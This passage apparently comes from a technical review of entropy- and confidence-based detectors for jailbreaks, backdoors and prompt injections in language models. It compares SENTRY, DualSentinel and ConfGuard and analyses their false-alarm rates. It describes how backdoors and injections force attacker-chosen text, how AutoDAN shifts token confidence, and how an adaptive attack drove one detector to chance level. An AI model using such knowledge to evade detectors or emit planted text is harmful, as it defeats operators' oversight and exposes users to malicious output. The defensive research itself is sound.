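Without the instruction, Vicuna 13B was more confident on the attack than on the benign prompt in about 95 per cent of pairs. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.953 for Vicuna 13B but lower it to 0.110 for Llama 2 13B.

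A likely explanation is that AutoDAN searches for prompts that make an agreeable opening more probable. If the search goes far enough, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one first token, but a less successful search may leave the probability split between complying and refusing.

The direction can also differ between attacks on the same model. On Vicuna 7B, confidence without the instruction had an AUROC of 0.797 for an attack that uses a cipher and 0.171 for AutoDAN.

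Chen and colleagues attribute the effect of the added instruction to how models distribute attention. On a benign prompt, the instruction strongly influences the model and raises its confidence. A jailbreak draws attention away from the instruction, so confidence rises less. In their analysis of Vicuna 7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token on benign prompts than on attacks, which supports this explanation.

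A one-sentence instruction that doesn't mention safety raised the AUROC on Vicuna 13B from 0.047 to 0.937. Rewriting the system prompt might change the detector's behaviour just as much, so operators would need to retest it after every rewrite. Different instructions gave AUROCs between 0.916 and 0.962 on Llama 2 7B, but that model's AUROC was already in the expected direction without an instruction.

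### Answers that an attacker dictates

Attackers sometimes want a model to output particular words, such as a link to a malicious website. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors and prompt injections that force a model to write text the attacker chose in advance. While the model wrote this text, its token entropy was mostly below 0.01 nats and changed little from one token to the next. They call this an entropy lull. In ordinary answers, entropy also fell close to zero at times but seldom stayed there.

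Pang and colleagues compute entropy from the renormalised top 20 probabilities. This entropy falls below 0.01 nats only when the top token has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A backdoor can make a model this certain because its training directly maximises the probability of the chosen text after the trigger. A prompt injection can do so by telling the model to copy text already in the prompt.

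SENTRY would miss these attacks. Under greedy decoding, a token's surprisal can't exceed the entropy, so a text with entropies below 0.01 would also score below 0.01, which is under the alarm threshold of 0.21 on Llama 3 8B.

Harmless answers can also contain lulls, for example when a model writes a common phrase or states a well-known fact. DualSentinel therefore uses two checks. The first tracks the average entropy of the last five tokens and flags the answer if this average stays stable and below 0.01 for six consecutive steps, or if the answer ends during a shorter lull.

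The second check stops the answer and runs the prompt again with an added instruction to reinterpret the request creatively. If the original request was for a proverb, the model now has a different task, so the lull should disappear. If a backdoor trigger or injected command is still in the prompt, the model should produce the same fixed text again. DualSentinel reports an attack only if there is a lull both times.

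The table gives average results for attacks that forced a long sentence. Alpaca contains general instructions, and XSum contains articles to summarise. ConfGuard, an earlier detector, looks for ten consecutive tokens with probabilities above 99 per cent and has no second check.

| Models and data | Attacks caught, DualSentinel | Benign prompts flagged, DualSentinel | Attacks caught, ConfGuard | Benign prompts flagged, ConfGuard |
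|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 96.7% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 32.9% |
| Llama 2, XSum | 96.5% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 96.5% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5, XSum | 99.5% | 4.0% | 99.7% | 16.4% |

DualSentinel catches slightly fewer attacks than ConfGuard but raises far fewer false alarms. When the target texts were short, DualSentinel caught an average of 92.3 per cent of attacks, while ConfGuard caught almost none because the texts were too short to contain ten confident tokens in a row. In a separate test without the second check, DualSentinel flagged more than 14 per cent of benign prompts, and adding the check at least halved that rate.

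On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DualSentinel caught between 87 and 100 per cent of prompt injections. It flagged 3.6 to 4.8 per cent of benign prompts from Alpaca and at most 0.4 per cent of those from XSum.

The highest false-alarm rate was 16 per cent, on Llama 2 13B with Alpaca. The preprint's abstract calls the false positives "near-zero", which doesn't fit that figure. The abstract of the version published at USENIX Security claims only "the lowest false positives" and limits the method to attacks that force a chosen text. A jailbreak that doesn't dictate the model's wording may not produce a stretch of low entropy.

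DualSentinel could also mistake ordinary refusals for attacks. The long target sentence in these experiments is a polite refusal, and at least a quarter of Llama 2's refusals in the SENTRY experiment had scores that round to 0.00. If a user makes a harmful request, the model may refuse in nearly fixed words. It may then refuse again when told to reinterpret the request, which would look like a successful attack. Alpaca and XSum consist mainly of harmless tasks, so false-alarm rates on them are weak evidence about this case.

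### Misleading text in questions about images

Zhao and colleagues tested how a model's uncertainty changes when misleading text pushes it towards a wrong answer. They added a false caption to some questions about images, and in others they started the model's reasoning with a false statement. The questions are harmless, so these prompts are not jailbreaks. The researchers measured entropy over the answer letters alone, so differences in wording did not affect the measurement.

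Both kinds of misleading text generally raised the entropy and lowered the probability of the correct letter. In two models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, false reasoning brought that probability close to zero but changed the entropy only moderately. Zhao and colleagues describe this as closer to being "confidently misled" than uncertain.

Entropy doesn't depend on which option is most likely, so it can stay nearly the same when a false statement moves most of the probability from the correct option to a wrong one. A less persuasive statement that left the two options equally likely would raise entropy.

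The models didn't usually express doubt. When the options included "I'm not sure", Vision-R1 chose it for 0.6 per cent of the ordinary questions and 0.3 per cent of those with a false caption. A short disclaimer after the false statement restored much of the probability of the correct letter, so the misleading text had not removed the model's ability to find the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether entropy on the original question predicts which answers a false caption will change. Its AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 across the five models. The original probability of the correct letter was a better predictor on every model, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73, but computing it requires the correct answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

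### Why the direction varies

The entropy of an answer depends on how tightly the context constrains it. A jailbreak can raise entropy by weakening a model's tendency to refuse without making any particular alternative likely. It can also lower entropy by making one particular opening almost certain.

A simple model of the first answer token shows both effects. Suppose every refusal starts with the same token, while an answer that complies can start in several ways. By the chain rule, the first-token entropy is the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying, plus the entropy of the compliant openings multiplied by the chance of complying. With assumed values, this gives:

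| Situation | Chance of refusal | Entropy of compliant openings (nats) | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Openly harmful request | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.066 |
| Attack that works half the time | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.193 |
| Attack that nearly always works, free wording | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.046 |
| Attack that nearly always works, fixed opening | 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 |

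An alarm for entropies above 0.6 would catch the two attacks that leave the wording open but miss the one that dictates it. An alarm for entropies below 0.1 would catch that attack but also flag ordinary refusals. Using both alarms would catch all three attacks but still flag refusals, so the detector would also have to identify refusals from the text of the answer. SENTRY's keyword search is a crude way to do this.

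This account fits the results on Llama 2, Vicuna and the hijacked models, but none of the experiments tests it directly. Researchers could test it by running attacks of increasing strength against one model and measuring the chance of refusal and the entropy at each strength. The account predicts that entropy rises and then falls as the attacks get stronger, provided that the strongest attacks also fix the opening of the answer.

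### Attackers who know the detector

To test whether an attacker could evade their detector, Chen and colleagues adapted an automated attack to target it on Vicuna 7B. With full access to the model and the detector, the attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.476, about chance level. Attacks they developed the same way on other models and then used on Vicuna were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.902 and 0.889.

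Rubenbauer and colleagues assume that attackers won't adapt to SENTRY and list this as a limitation. The model itself may also be untrustworthy. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can alter a model's uncertainty without changing its answers.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Precision depends heavily on the share of prompts that are adversarial, and most of these experiments use a far higher share than a typical service would receive. In SENTRY's main test, a third of the prompts were adversarial, and its precision on Llama 3 8B was 0.72.

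SENTRY flags a quarter of benign prompts by design, because its threshold is the third quartile of benign scores. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and SENTRY catches 98 per cent of attacks, which was its recall on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In a million prompts, it would catch 980 of the 1,000 attacks and flag 249,750 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Only about 0.4 per cent of the 250,730 flagged prompts would be attacks.

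The same calculation for DualSentinel uses its average detection rate for four kinds of prompt injection and its false-alarm rate on Alpaca. The last two columns give the share of alarms that would be real:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Attacks 1 in 1,000 | Attacks 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTRY | 98% | 25% | 0.4% | 17% |
| DualSentinel, Llama 2 13B | 93% | 16% | 0.6% | 23% |
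| DualSentinel, Qwen2.5 14B | 93% | 3% | 3.0% | 62% |

The two detectors are designed to detect different attacks, so the table doesn't rank them, but it does show how much the false-alarm rate matters. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with 98 per cent recall must flag no more than about 0.1 per cent of benign prompts for at least half of its alarms to be real.

A threshold that strict needs thousands of benign prompts to set, because 50 prompts are too few to measure a rate of one in 1,000. Even SENTRY's much looser threshold may not transfer to other prompts. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 other prompts that Llama 3 8B had not refused, the interquartile mean was 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the original 50. The threshold of 0.21 from the small sample would therefore probably flag about half of the larger one, though Rubenbauer and colleagues describe the small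 sample as fairly generalisable. Some of the 2,000 prompts may have been harmful requests that the model answered. But if half of benign traffic exceeded the threshold, only about 0.2 per cent of alarms would be real.

Blocking every flagged prompt would then be impractical. Even at the intended rate, SENTRY would block about 255 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped. An operator could instead send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check, but that check would have to run on a quarter of all traffic.
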